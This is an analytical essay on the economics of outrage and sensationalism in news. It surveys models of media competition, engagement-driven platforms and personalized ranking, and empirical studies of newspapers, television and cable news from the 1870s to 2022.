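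Competition can increase what a newspaper gains by printing a story. If people would buy a paper even without the story, a monopolist gains no readers by printing it, but a paper with a rival can win readers from that rival. Besley and Prat add that a politician who wants to bribe several papers into silence has to pay each one what it would earn by breaking the story alone, so the total bribe rises with the number of papers.

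The result holds only if the political payoff grows more slowly than profits as readership grows. But an editor who values every converted reader also has more to gain from propaganda in a bigger city. The evidence on city size is also mixed. Gentzkow and colleagues found that independent papers' share of circulation rose fastest in the cities that grew most, but Hirano and Snyder could attribute little of the long decline in partisanship to population.

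The model treats one kind of outrage, editorializing that conveys no real information, as a way of suppressing a story. This fits the papers that called the Crédit Mobilier letter a libel without reporting its contents. Larger markets should reduce this kind of outrage, but only because the marginal readers want information. If those readers were instead 5,000 people who would buy the paper if there were a villain on the front page, the same formula would make a growing city's newspapers angrier. New York in the 1890s seems to have had many readers of both kinds.

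### Readers who want to hear that they are right

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, start with a reader who holds a belief and dislikes news that contradicts it. Somebody who thinks corporate executives are crooks, for example, would rather read about their indictments than their accomplishments. All newspapers receive the same data, d, but can slant their reports by leaving facts out. A reader with belief b who reads a report n gets

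utility = u − χ(n − d)² − φ(n − b)² − price

where u is the basic value of reading a paper. The χ term is a penalty for slant, since even biased readers dislike blatant distortion, and the φ term is a penalty for disagreement. If the two penalties have equal weight, the reader's ideal report is halfway between the facts and the belief.

If readers care only about accuracy (φ = 0), papers report accurately, and competition only lowers the price. If all readers share one belief, a monopolist slants toward it. Two rivals slant just as much but charge less. This fits the price war between Hearst and Pulitzer but not their efforts to outdo each other in indignation, because in the model neither paper has a reason to go beyond the slant its readers like best.

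The result is different when readers are divided. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the two penalties have equal weight, and the facts are at 0. A monopolist aims at the middle and reports 0, unless readers are so far apart that it would earn more by giving some of them up. Two rivals aim at −1.5 and 1.5, beyond any reader's beliefs, and print −0.75 and 0.75. They move this far apart because two similar papers have to undercut each other, while two very different ones can both charge more, since few readers would switch for a slightly lower price. A single owner of both papers would have no rival to undercut, so it would not aim beyond the most extreme readers.

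The model's strongest prediction depends on a cover price, which most news websites and social feeds don't have. If access is free and advertisers pay the same for every reader, the only incentive left in the model is to gain a larger share of the audience, which pulls both rivals toward the middle. Polarized free outlets need another explanation, perhaps that people with strong views would rather read nothing than read a centrist outlet.

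Slant also differs from outrage. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine unemployment rising from 6.1% to 6.3% and two honest-looking stories about it, headlined "Recession Fears Grow" and "Turnaround in Sight". A newspaper can profit as much from pleasing optimists as from pleasing people looking for someone to blame. The model predicts outrage only if the belief readers want confirmed is that somebody is guilty.

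If it is, the model implies that outrage is least reliable when nobody in the audience disputes it. When readers disagree, a conscientious person can recover all the facts by reading both papers, because each prints what the other omits. But reading a second paper doesn't help when readers agree, because both papers omit the same facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this in coverage of foreign countries and crime.

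A small change in assumptions reverses the prediction about competition. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005), outlets also slant toward their customers' beliefs, but they do it to build a reputation for quality. Slant should then be less severe when people receive independent evidence of what really happened, and competition between separately owned outlets can reduce it. *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2012) estimated a model on American newspapers of the early twentieth century. It found that households preferred like-minded news and that papers used their politics to differ from competitors. Competition also increased the diversity of views on sale, though papers with different views can all be calm in tone.

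### Rivals that split the revenue

Cagé's *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation* (2014) leaves beliefs out of its model. Readers agree on what makes a newspaper good and differ only in how much they would pay for quality. Each reader buys at most one newspaper, and a reader with willingness to pay γ gets a payoff of γn − p from a newspaper of quality n at price p. Quality comes mainly from journalists, and its cost does not depend on how many copies the newspaper sells. Newspapers choose their quality first and then their prices.

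If a monopoly newspaper has 100,000 readers who would each pay 60 cents more per year for one more reporter, hiring that reporter would bring in $60,000. The reporter costs $50,000, so the paper hires one. If a rival then takes half the readers, the same reporter would bring in only $30,000 at either paper. Neither paper would hire one, so every reader would have a worse newspaper than before, even though the town would have two newsrooms.

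In Cagé's formal version, this happens when readers have similar values of γ. When they differ widely, the entrant can sell to people who bought nothing before, and the rivals move apart to avoid a price war. One ends up better than the monopolist's paper was, and the other worse. (An entrant that wins its audience from entertainment rather than from other news sellers would likewise take less revenue from them.)

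An extension of the model separates hard news from soft news. It assumes that readers value the two equally on average and that both cost the same to produce, but that tastes for soft news vary more, as when some readers follow football closely and others ignore it. Competing papers differentiate themselves in soft news because tastes vary most there. Over a middle range of costs, a monopolist offers good hard news and poor soft news. With two rivals, one offers good soft news but both offer poor hard news, so competition worsens coverage of public affairs even though readers are still just as interested in it.

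This could affect outrage in either direction. Less political coverage could mean fewer accusations against politicians, but an angry column is cheaper than an investigation, so a newspaper with few reporters might fill the gap with opinion. Neither effect is in the model, which Cagé built to study voter turnout and tested on French local newspapers.

### Choosing what one would rather not have

In all of these models, people who buy a paper are better off for having bought it. This treats what people do as evidence of what they want, which economists call revealed preference. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) analyze what happens when behavior doesn't show what people want. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the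 guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away.

Their user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each post, there is a probability q that the considered side still wants more. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when the impulsive side lets go, and there is a probability p that the last post was tempting enough to prevent that. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". A post is worth v on average to the considered side while its interest lasts, and the time could have earned W elsewhere. The expected totals for a visit are

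posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts that the considered side wanted, and the second covers the ones it didn't. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Posts viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds considered interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
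| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

If a platform measures only the length of visits, every row after the first looks like an improvement. But the very moreish content nearly triples engagement while removing almost all of the benefit to the user. If p rises to about 0.91, the user views 15 posts and gains nothing. At any higher p, the considered side refuses to visit, so engagement falls from 15 posts to zero. This would explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. It also means that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero welfare.

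This result arises even though the platform in the model wants its users to be happy, because it misreads their behavior. A restaurant could make the same mistake, but it knows what is in its food and changes its menu slowly, whereas a platform chooses from an enormous, constantly changing stock of posts without seeing how any of them affects the user.

But maximizing engagement isn't always harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it comes close to maximizing welfare if no content is very moreish and all content has about the same value. It goes wrong if the most engaging content is more moreish or takes longer to deliver less, like a long series of repair videos when a short one would do. If moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and welfare rise together up to a point and then diverge.

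Whether people regret reading outrage or are glad they read it is an empirical question. Someone who reads that the mayor gutted fire inspections may be furious and, on reflection, glad to know. High click rates on such stories can't show which is true, because people click on both kinds of content.

Asking people helps, but it has limits. A platform could ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. The gap estimates p/(1 − p), and so measures moreishness. But shrinking the gap would be a bad goal, because people who never open the app have no regrets about it. Surveys also produce far less data than clicks do, and respondents may give the answer that sounds respectable. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a person's reflective side as the real person, which is partly a moral choice.

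Adding a profit motive makes matters worse. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that, in theory, a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that hurts users, as long as it makes them stay longer. A platform that sells subscriptions loses this incentive, because harmful content lowers what people will pay, unless they feel they must stay because everyone else is there. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues) reports that hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on social media, so the premise that harmful content can make users stay longer is realistic for at least one kind of content.

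Whether competition between platforms can fix this depends on how many users are naive, according to Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2025) in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*. In their model, each of two platforms chooses what share of its feed to fill with harmful but engaging content, and a larger share keeps people there longer. Naive users ignore the harm when they decide which platform to join, while rational users take it into account.

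Suppose each user of the dominant platform spends 60 minutes a day on it if its feed is entirely harmful, and 40 minutes if the feed is just mild enough for rational users to join. The platform can have all users for 40 minutes or only the naive ones for 60. If more than two-thirds are naive, it chooses the entirely harmful feed. A smaller rival then attracts the rational users and makes its own feed as harmful as they will tolerate. Weakening the dominant platform doesn't help anybody in this situation. But if enough users are rational and neither platform has an advantage, competition pushes each to be less harmful than the other until neither feed is harmful at all.

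### One front page or a hundred

Ranking can give each reader a different lead story, which none of these models includes. A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter even if readers' tastes stay the same.

A news site has 100 readers and two possible lead stories. Every reader clicks the plain story with probability 0.10. Outrage-prone readers click the outrage story with probability 0.30, and the others click it with probability 0.05. An editor has to choose one lead for everyone, while a personalized ranker shows each reader the story they are more likely to click. Both choose stories to maximize clicks.

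If 30 of the 100 readers are outrage-prone, the outrage story gets an expected 30 × 0.30 + 70 × 0.05 = 12.5 clicks, against 10 for the plain story, so the editor shows it to everyone. The ranker shows it only to those 30 and gives the other 70 the plain story, for an expected 9 + 7 = 16 clicks. If only 15 readers are outrage-prone, the outrage story would get the editor 8.75 clicks, so the editor runs the plain story instead. The ranker still shows the outrage story to those 15, for a total of 4.5 + 8.5 = 13 clicks.

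| Outrage-prone readers | Who selects | Readers shown outrage | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Editor | 100 | 12.5 |
| 30 | Ranker | 30 | 16 |
| 15 | Editor | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | Ranker | 15 | 13 |

Personalization earns more clicks in both cases, but 70 fewer readers see outrage in one and 15 more see it in the other. The editor breaks even at 20 outrage-prone readers, a fifth of the audience, and shows outrage to everyone above that number and to no one below it. Just over a fifth of readers can therefore determine what the rest see. A personalized ranker has no such threshold, so whether it increases total exposure depends on what the editor would have done.

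The ranker changes who sees outrage as well as total exposure to it. It shows outrage to the people most likely to respond, and if the site ranks stories this way every day, the same people see outrage every day.

### What a ranker changes when tastes stay the same

The ranker in this example knows each reader's type, while real rankers have to estimate it. If this one classifies 80% of each group correctly, then with 15 outrage-prone readers it shows the outrage story to 12 of them and to 17 people who would have preferred the plain one. That means 29 readers see the outrage story instead of 15. The ranker still gets 11.55 clicks to the editor's 10, so a site that considers only clicks has no reason to return to the editor's choice despite these errors.

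*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports an experiment that compared an algorithm with human editors at a German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. The experiment left the first three stories on the homepage alone. In a random half of cases, an algorithm chose the fourth from the roughly 80 articles that editors had put on the page, using each visitor's past clicks and the current clicks of others. Its choices got about 4% more clicks than the editors' choices, after adjustment for differences between users. The gain was 18.5% for people with 50 past visits, but the editors did better for those with three or fewer. Most of the advantage seems to have come from information about the individual rather than from automation itself. The algorithm predicted interest in categories of news, so the experiment doesn't show whether it favored angrier stories.

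Speed is another difference, because a ranker can adjust while a story is still running. In the German experiment, the algorithm fell behind the editors when a coding error stopped updates to personal data for a week. But the editors also did better on days with surprising news, when past clicks were a poor guide. A fast system can respond to anger while it lasts, but somebody has to notice a new kind of event first.

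The number of options may matter more than either. In a version with five grievances instead of one, 15 of the 100 readers are furious at landlords, another 15 at cyclists, and so on, while 25 aren't outrage-prone at all. Each group clicks its own outrage story with probability 0.30, and everyone else clicks it with probability 0.05. Any single outrage story would get an editor only 8.75 clicks, fewer than the plain story, so the plain story leads and nobody sees outrage. A ranker that has all five outrage stories shows each group its own, so 75 people see outrage and the ranker gets 25 clicks in total. Grievances too narrow for any front page become profitable once a ranker can show each one to the readers who share it.

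Finally, an editor may want something besides clicks. With 30 outrage-prone readers, the outrage story leads by only 2.5 clicks, so an editor willing to lose three to keep outrage off the front page runs the plain story. Replacing this editor with the ranker raises exposure to the outrage story from zero to 30 readers. Other aims can favor outrage. With 15 outrage-prone readers, an editor with a grudge against the mayor loses only 1.25 clicks by showing the accusation to all 100 readers, and the party editors of 1872 presumably accepted such losses.

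A ranking formula can also include other aims, through penalties like the one for "not interested". Commercial editors may differ less from rankers than they think. At the German site, the categories editors favored for the homepage were largely those that drew the most clicks, and Claussen and colleagues concluded that the gap between the editors' goals and the algorithm's was probably small.

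## Studies of competition and sensational news

In economists' models, a new competitor can make the news angrier, calmer, more varied or thinner, depending on what the audience wants and who pays. To find out which happens, some researchers have tracked newspapers and newscasts as competitors entered the market, and others have compared countries with more and less crowded television markets. Hardly any of them measured outrage. They counted reporters, political stories, crimes, close-ups and background music, so most of their results concern sensationalism or the supply of hard news.

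### When a newspaper gets a rival

The most careful evidence on newspapers comes from Cagé (2017), *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition*, which covers 287 French local dailies from 1944 to 2014. When a new paper opened in a county (a French *département*), Cagé compared that county with similar ones that gained no paper in the same years. Publishers may have preferred counties where the existing paper was already failing, which would make its later decline look like an effect of the newcomer. But Cagé reports in the published version that the two groups of counties had followed similar trends before the new paper opened, which makes this less of a worry.

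The existing papers lost nearly 20% of their circulation, while the county's total circulation rose only a little. Their revenue fell by 38–43%, and they employed 19–35% fewer journalists. The county as a whole had no more journalists than before. Some had moved to the new paper, where they covered much the same events as their former colleagues.

Hard news declined too. In data from 2005 to 2012, an additional newspaper was associated with 25–32% less hard news in each paper, and hard news made up a 9–13% smaller share of the total. At the middle of both ranges, a paper with 30 columns of hard news and 60 of soft news, about the usual French mix, would print about 21 columns of hard news and 51 of soft news once it had another rival. The paper would therefore print less of both, rather than replace hard news with soft news. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on journalists because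 it covers only eight of the seventy years.

Less hard news also doesn't necessarily mean more outrage. If a fifth of the hard-news columns accuse somebody of wrongdoing and the soft news accuses nobody, the accusations in this example shrink from six columns to about four. Cagé's figures measure the amount of news and its subjects, so they can't show whether accusations declined this way or whether cheap opinion pieces replaced the lost hard news.

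Existing papers lost half of their journalists where people had similar tastes, but Cagé found little effect in more varied counties in the recent period. This fits the American finding in *Competition and Ideological Diversity* that rivals widened the choice of political views, since a new Democratic paper could sell to Democrats who had been reading a Republican one for lack of an alternative. Gentzkow and colleagues concluded that the market supplied too little diversity, but this could be wrong if their model misdescribes how publishers decide to open a paper. Another newspaper therefore seems to widen the choice of views when readers disagree, but to reduce news coverage when their tastes are similar.

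Television also competed with newspapers. The Federal Communications Commission stopped licensing new American stations between 1948 and 1952, mostly because of engineering problems. Some mid-sized cities had just received a station, while similar cities had to wait for years. *Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2020) uses this accident of timing as an instrument to study television's effects on newspapers. This design is better than the French one because the newspapers' own prospects had little to do with which cities had to wait.

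Television reduced newspaper circulation by 2.8% and the amount of national advertising by 3.1%. Evening papers, which competed with it most directly, suffered most. Angelucci and colleagues classified the contents of 103 papers on two days a year from 1946 to 1955. After television arrived, papers printed fewer national stories and less original reporting. They also printed fewer local stories, rather than specializing in them, even though early television offered mainly national news. Here, too, the researchers sorted stories by type and origin, so their data can't show whether the remaining stories became angrier.

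### Dutch television after 1989

Television researchers have looked more closely at how newscasts present the news. The Netherlands is a useful case because its public broadcaster, NOS, had the only national television newscast until 1989, when the commercial broadcaster RTL started a rival. By 2007 there were seven commercial channels, and the amount of news on Dutch television had grown about fivefold.

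In the Dutch-language study *Over competitie in de televisienieuwsmarkt en sensationeel nieuws als publiekstrekker*, Nuijten, Hendriks Vettehen and colleagues coded newscasts at fifteen points between 1980 and 2004. Dramatic subjects and sounds became more common, as did close-ups, stories about individuals and comments from ordinary people, but the increase was less consistent than many critics feared. In *Arousing news characteristics in Dutch television news 1990-2004*, Hendriks Vettehen, Beentjes and colleagues (2011) then examined how competition might have caused the increase. They coded 3,024 stories from six programs for six features likely to arouse viewers, all of which became more common. The commercial newcomers used these features more than the public broadcaster did, and existing programs added more of them in response.

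It matters how much of the increase came from each source. If only the newcomers are sensational, people who stay with their old program see no change, but if existing programs become more sensational too, everyone is affected. *News in an Age of Competition* (Hendriks Vettehen, Nuijten and Beentjes, 2005), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, makes it possible to separate the two sources for a few features. It coded 698 stories from the spring of 1995 and the spring of 2001. Between those dates, a second commercial broadcaster, SBS, launched a newscast that aired just before the other two. The table gives the percentage of stories with each feature.

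| Feature | NOS 1995 | NOS 2001 | RTL 1995 | RTL 2001 | SBS 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic subject (crime, disaster, death) | 56 | 45 | 51 | 50 | 54 |
| Dramatic pictures | 52 | 36 | 48 | 42 | 48 |
| Somebody voices an emotion | 11 | 26 | 18 | 14 | 23 |
| Ordinary people comment | 20 | 26 | 30 | 24 | 46 |
| Close-up of a face | 7 | 21 | 7 | 22 | 32 |

Across all programs, ordinary people commented in 25% of stories in 1995 and 31% in 2001. The newcomer, SBS, accounts for the whole increase, since the 2001 figure without it is also 25%. Close-ups, however, tripled on both existing newscasts.

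The subjects of the news did not become more dramatic in these six years, and on the public newscast they became less so. About half of all stories already had a dramatic subject in 1995, which may have left little room for more. Viewers' tastes may also set a limit. Nuijten and colleagues cite their own experiment, in which people liked stories better as they became more arousing, but only up to a point, after which they liked them less. Dramatic subjects did increase in the longer series, so most of that increase presumably came before 1995 or after 2001, or from other programs.

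The row on emotions is the closest measure of outrage, because it includes anger along with happiness, sadness and fear. Voiced emotion more than doubled on NOS, the public newscast, and showed no significant change on RTL. If the need for advertising revenue had caused the increase, RTL should have changed more than NOS. However, each figure is based on fewer than 170 stories from two weeks of news, so a few emotional events could have produced much of the difference.

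None of the Dutch studies has a comparison country that kept its monopoly. Cameras became lighter and digital editing became cheaper during the same years, and either change could have led to more close-ups and faster cutting even without a new competitor. Nuijten and colleagues point to similar changes in Sweden and Denmark, where commercial news also arrived around that time. In Sweden, the public newscasts came to resemble the commercial ones. But Swedish and Danish broadcasters got the new equipment too, so these cases don't rule out technology as the cause.

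### American television before social media

American networks had competed with one another from the start, so researchers in the United States have mostly measured trends. In 1992, Slattery and Hakanen repeated a 1976 study of ten Pennsylvania stations, reporting the results in *Sensationalism versus public affairs content of local TV news*. The stations gave significantly more time to sensational and human-interest stories than in 1976, and less to local government, politics and education. In *The expression of localism*, Slattery, Hakanen and Doremus found that the stations also covered outlying towns more than before, so they had changed what they covered in their area without losing interest in it.

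National newscasts changed more in style than in subject. Slattery, Doremus and Marcus compared the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC in 1968, 1980 and 1996, in a study summarized by Nuijten and colleagues. The share of sensational subjects grew but was still fairly small in 1996. "Embedded sensationalism", the sensational treatment of an otherwise unsensational subject, grew considerably. For example, a report on a budget vote might open with a weeping pensioner. This change, which a count of crime stories would miss, could well bring more outrage, because telling a political story through a victim encourages viewers to look for someone to blame.

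The increase in scandal coverage is more direct evidence, since a scandal nearly always has somebody to blame. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of newspaper front-page stories that emphasized scandal rose from one in 25 in 1977 to one in eight in 1997. In the wider sample of the center's *Changing Definitions of News*, 32% of stories had a traditional hard-news emphasis in 1977 and 15% were feature or scandal stories. By 1997, the traditional share had fallen to a quarter and the feature and scandal share had risen to more than 40%.

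A comparison of two years can mislead, though, because events change the news much faster than markets do. Hard news made up 45.5% of stories on the three network newscasts in June 2001 and 80% in October, after the September 11 attacks. By early 2002 it had fallen to 52%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *TV News Reverts to Pre-Sept. 11 Patterns*. A researcher who compared only June and October 2001 would have found a revival of serious journalism, even though the same three networks were competing for the same viewers throughout.

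Comparisons over longer periods are less affected by this problem, and they show change in the same direction. The political scientist John Zaller found that the share of network news stories containing nothing of use to a person as a citizen rose from 42% in 1969 to 64% in 1997. Growing competition for viewers could explain the rise, but so could cost-cutting and changes in what journalists considered news.

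If competition made the news softer, softer news should have attracted viewers. Zaller tested this in *Market Demand for Civic Affairs News* with Nielsen ratings for the three networks in 1995 and 1996. An assistant rated each story's civic content from one to five. A terrorist attack raises both the audience and the amount of serious news, which would distort a simple comparison of ratings with content, so Zaller compared the networks with each other to cancel out events that affected all of them.

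Networks lost audience share when they ran more civic news than their competitors. They gained share when they ran more about the murder trial of the former football star O. J. Simpson, though the second result was marginally significant. During the trial, NBC spent 3.6 minutes per broadcast on the case and ABC spent 2.1. Over the two years, NBC rose from a distant second place to a tie with ABC for first.

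The effects were small, but Zaller thinks one should expect this from competent managers. The economist James Hamilton argues that news directors choose a mix that attracts marginal viewers without driving off the regular ones. If all three networks had already found roughly the best mix, a little more or less civic news would barely change any network's ratings. So competition could strongly influence the news even if the effects measured in the ratings were small.

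A large study of local stations reached the opposite conclusion: "Quality, it turns out, sells" (Pew Research Center 1999). KARE in Minneapolis, for example, built its main newscast around a five-to-six-minute report on a major issue and was gaining viewers. Zaller objects that the study's quality scores depended on measures such as the number of sources, so a well-sourced report on an ax murder could outscore a plain one on the city council. It is also hard to tell cause from effect. WCTV in Tallahassee covered statehouse politics and dominated its market, but a station that already dominates its market can more easily afford such coverage. Still, the examples show that a local station could do well without leading on crime, much as the *New York Times* did in the 1890s.

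### Comparisons between countries

In 2007 Tony Blair, about to retire as British prime minister, complained that news producers found an interesting story "less powerful than something that makes you angry or shocked". *Competitive pressure and arousing television news* (Hendriks Vettehen, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) quotes this speech and tests the idea on 3,028 stories from that autumn, taken from 12 newscasts in seven markets: France, the Netherlands, the two language communities of Belgium, mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Comparing markets in the same year largely rules out new cameras as an explanation, because everyone could buy them by then, but other differences between countries could also affect the results.

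Newscasts in the more competitive European markets had more dramatic pictures, faster cutting and more ordinary people than those in the less competitive ones, but they did not cover dramatic subjects more often (41% of stories, against 45%). In the Chinese-speaking markets, dramatic subjects made up 28% of stories where competition was stronger and 3% where it was weaker. However, the 3% comes from a single program on CCTV, mainland China's state broadcaster. Government control of the news explains the program's lack of crime and disaster stories at least as well as the absence of rivals does.

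The European comparison also has a problem, because its markets differed mostly in population. Hendriks Vettehen and colleagues classed France and the Netherlands as highly competitive and the two Belgian markets as less so, although each of the four had two main newscasts. The stakes are higher in a bigger market because one percent of the audience is worth more to advertisers, but this is not what most people mean by competition.

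In *Crime News and its Antecedents*, Walgrave and Sadicaris compared crime news on 21 stations in ten countries, including Canada and Turkey. Crime was the most common subject, at 17.4% of stories, ahead of politics at 12.3%. Private stations covered it more than public ones did, even after the study adjusted for each country's crime rate. Competition had little effect on the amount of crime news but was clearly associated with more sensational presentation. On the Flemish public channel VRT, 8% of crime stories had a sensational feature, compared with 89% on the Turkish commercial channel Star.

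Crime news probably lends itself to outrage because it involves victims and culprits, but Walgrave and Sadicaris's measure of sensationalism doesn't separate outrage from other features. They counted a story as sensational if it had any one of several features, such as violent images, music, a gunshot, crying, or people showing strong sadness, fear, fury or joy. A report with a furious relative therefore gets the same score as one with mournful music.

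The largest of these studies separates two things that people often lump together as "market pressure". Viewers can be spread over many channels that live on public money, which makes a market fragmented but not very commercial. Or a few channels can share the whole audience and live on advertising. Arbaoui, De Swert and van der Brug (2020), in *Sensationalism in news coverage*, measured both conditions in 14 television systems and coded news on 29 stations for three kinds of sensationalism:

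- **Subjects**, such as crime, disasters, sex and celebrities, were more common in fragmented markets, but only on commercial channels.
- **Form**, such as music and slow motion, was more sensational in fragmented markets on commercial and public channels alike.
- **Vivid storytelling**, which they measured by the presence of ordinary people, increased with the system's dependence on commercial revenue and not with fragmentation.

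Walgrave and Sadicaris found no clear effect of competition on the amount of crime news, which is slightly at odds with the result for subjects. The broader list of subjects may explain the difference. The two studies also appear to share many of their newscasts, from December 2006 to April 2007, which partly explains why their results on form agree.

Neither study can show that competition caused the sensationalism. Each country has one value for fragmentation, so 14 systems give only 14 values, and countries also differ in their politics, broadcasting law and training of journalists. Walgrave and Sadicaris repeated their analysis leaving out each station in turn, and the link between competition and sensational form held. But both Turkish stations were extreme, and this check never removed both at once.

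### Who pays, and who owns the station

Sources of revenue probably explain much of why newspapers became thinner when a rival arrived, while newscasts became more vivid. French papers had to split a limited amount of money from readers and advertisers, so they spent less on journalists. A commercial newscast charges viewers nothing and earns money only if they keep watching, and close-ups and music are cheap ways to hold their attention. Less reporting and more sensational reporting can also occur together. Walgrave and Sadicaris found that stations with smaller newsrooms relied more on victims and bystanders to tell their crime stories.

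Public funding weakens the pull toward sensational subjects. In the 14-system study, fragmentation was not associated with more sensational subjects on public channels, and in the Netherlands the public newscast covered fewer of them as its competitors multiplied. Public funding protects much less against sensational form. A public broadcaster has to justify its budget by reaching a large audience, and it can add music to a report on pensions without giving up the subject.

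Public ownership does not guarantee less sensational news, even in the choice of subjects. In the Chinese-speaking markets, Hendriks Vettehen and colleagues found more dramatic subjects on stations with state money than on fully private ones (23% against 12%). Since CCTV had hardly any, the high figure must come from the other station in that group, Taiwan's TTV, which competed with four other broadcasters with main newscasts and 13 cable news networks. But TTV is an odd example of public television, because the government finished selling its shares on September 6, 2007, the first day of the sample. Wang (2012), in *Presentation and impact of market-driven journalism on sensationalism in global TV news*, compared 14 countries and found more sensational news in systems that mix public and commercial channels than in purely commercial ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if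 public channels made their commercial competitors less sensational.

Walgrave and Sadicaris suggest that a large public broadcaster might still make its commercial rivals' news less sensational by keeping the market from fragmenting, but their data can't test this. They calculated fragmentation by adding the audience shares of the public broadcaster and its biggest private competitor and reversing the result, so a country with a popular public channel tends to count as less fragmented by definition. If such a country has less sensational crime news, the reason may be weak competition or whatever made the public channel popular.

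## Cable television before and during the social media era

From the 1950s until the early 1980s, American television news faced little competition from entertainment. Viewers had little to watch besides ABC, CBS and NBC, which competed with one another but all showed the news in the early evening. The networks often ran their news divisions at a loss because serious reporting brought prestige and pleased the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed their stations.

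Cable television ended this arrangement. About a fifth of households subscribed in 1980, the year CNN started, and more than half did by 1990. By 1997, CNN, Fox News and MSNBC were competing with each other and with more than 40 other stations, according to *A very simple explanation for why politics is broken*. Viewers bored by a report on tariffs could switch to a ball game or a film. The cable news channels also had no sitcoms to pay for their reporting, so they couldn't run the news at a loss.

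Political talk radio grew rapidly in the same years. Many people attribute its growth, and sometimes that of Fox News, to the end of a federal rule called the Fairness Doctrine.

### What the Fairness Doctrine covered

The FCC adopted the doctrine in 1949. It required holders of broadcast licenses to give time to controversial issues of public importance and to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. It did not require equal time, so a station could answer ten minutes of conservative commentary on Monday with a liberal guest on Thursday. (Equal opportunities for political candidates come from a separate law, which is still in force.)

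The fairness doctrine never applied to newspapers. The FCC extended it to programs that local cable operators produced themselves, but it probably never covered national cable channels. Fox News would therefore probably have been free to take sides even if the doctrine had survived.

The related personal attack rule, which the FCC codified in 1967, came closer to regulating outrage. A station that broadcast an attack on someone's honesty or character while discussing a controversial issue had to notify that person and offer time to reply. The rule exempted newscasts and news interviews. The best-known case began in 1964, when the Reverend Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook on a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. The station refused to give Cook free time to reply, and in 1969 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's order to provide it. Angry political radio existed under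 the fairness doctrine, but the rules made it more expensive, since a station that aired a fifteen-minute attack might have to give away another fifteen minutes it could have sold.

The FCC stopped enforcing the Fairness Doctrine in August 1987, shortly after President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have made it law. Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went national a year later. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, found that the share of AM stations with a news or talk format rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995.

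Talk radio's growth followed the repeal of the Fairness Doctrine, but the doctrine ended everywhere on the same day, which leaves no comparison group of stations that kept it. Music was also moving to FM, where it sounded better, so AM stations needed something cheap to fill their schedules. Satellites made it easy to distribute one host's show to hundreds of them. The personal attack rule also stayed on the books until 2000, so it formally applied to the first twelve years of Limbaugh's national program. The repeal probably made talk radio's growth easier, but it's hard to say how much of that growth would have happened anyway.

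### Outrage by medium in 2009

Berry and Sobieraj found that outrage in newspaper columns increased after 1975, and they also measured it on cable television, radio and political blogs. *The Outrage Industry* (2014) examines ten weeks of material from 2009 and counts thirteen kinds of outrage, including name-calling, mockery and character assassination. Every cable episode in the sample contained at least one instance, as did nearly all of the radio programs and about four-fifths of the blog posts. Conservative sources used roughly 50% more outrage than liberal ones, though it was common in both.

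These figures describe only evening opinion shows and political talk radio. A cable channel's afternoon coverage of a hurricane would presumably score much lower. Berry and Sobieraj have no earlier measurements for cable or radio, so their counts show that the level was high in 2009 but not when it rose. The format was already well established when they collected the material that spring, months before Facebook made a ranked feed its default.

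Berry and Sobieraj attribute the success of outrage programming mainly to the economics of a divided audience. In 1970, a network needed tens of millions of viewers, so it had reason to avoid offending any large group of them. A cable host could make money from two or three million loyal viewers and lose nothing by insulting people who would never watch.

### Winning viewers from rivals or from entertainment

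*The Business of the Culture War* (Noy and Rao 2026, first circulated in 2025) examines why cable news covers what it does. The two economists used a language model to sort national television news from 1968 to 2022 and televised campaign advertisements from 1960 to 2022 into 88 topics. They labeled topics such as jobs, taxes and healthcare as economic, and topics such as race, gender, crime and immigration as cultural. To check this division, they had a clustering algorithm split the 25 topics with complete results into two groups without using the labels. The resulting groups closely matched the hand-labeled ones.

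Politicians and cable channels emphasize very different topics. Levine's *The Democratic Party and the media environment* takes the following figures from a research paper. In the 2016 election cycle, about three-quarters of political advertising concerned the economy, compared with a quarter of cable news coverage. Since 2000, political advertisements have been almost ten times as likely as cable news to discuss corporate taxes, while cable news has been almost ten times as likely as the advertisements to discuss LGBTQ issues. By 2022, 70% of cable coverage was about cultural issues.

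Noy and Rao explain the difference by where an additional viewer comes from. A channel can "poach" a viewer from a competing news channel, or it can "mobilize" someone who would otherwise watch entertainment or nothing. Poaching is central to most models of competition between news sellers, but a cable channel that broadcasts news all day competes with football and sitcoms far more than a network with an hour or two of news does.

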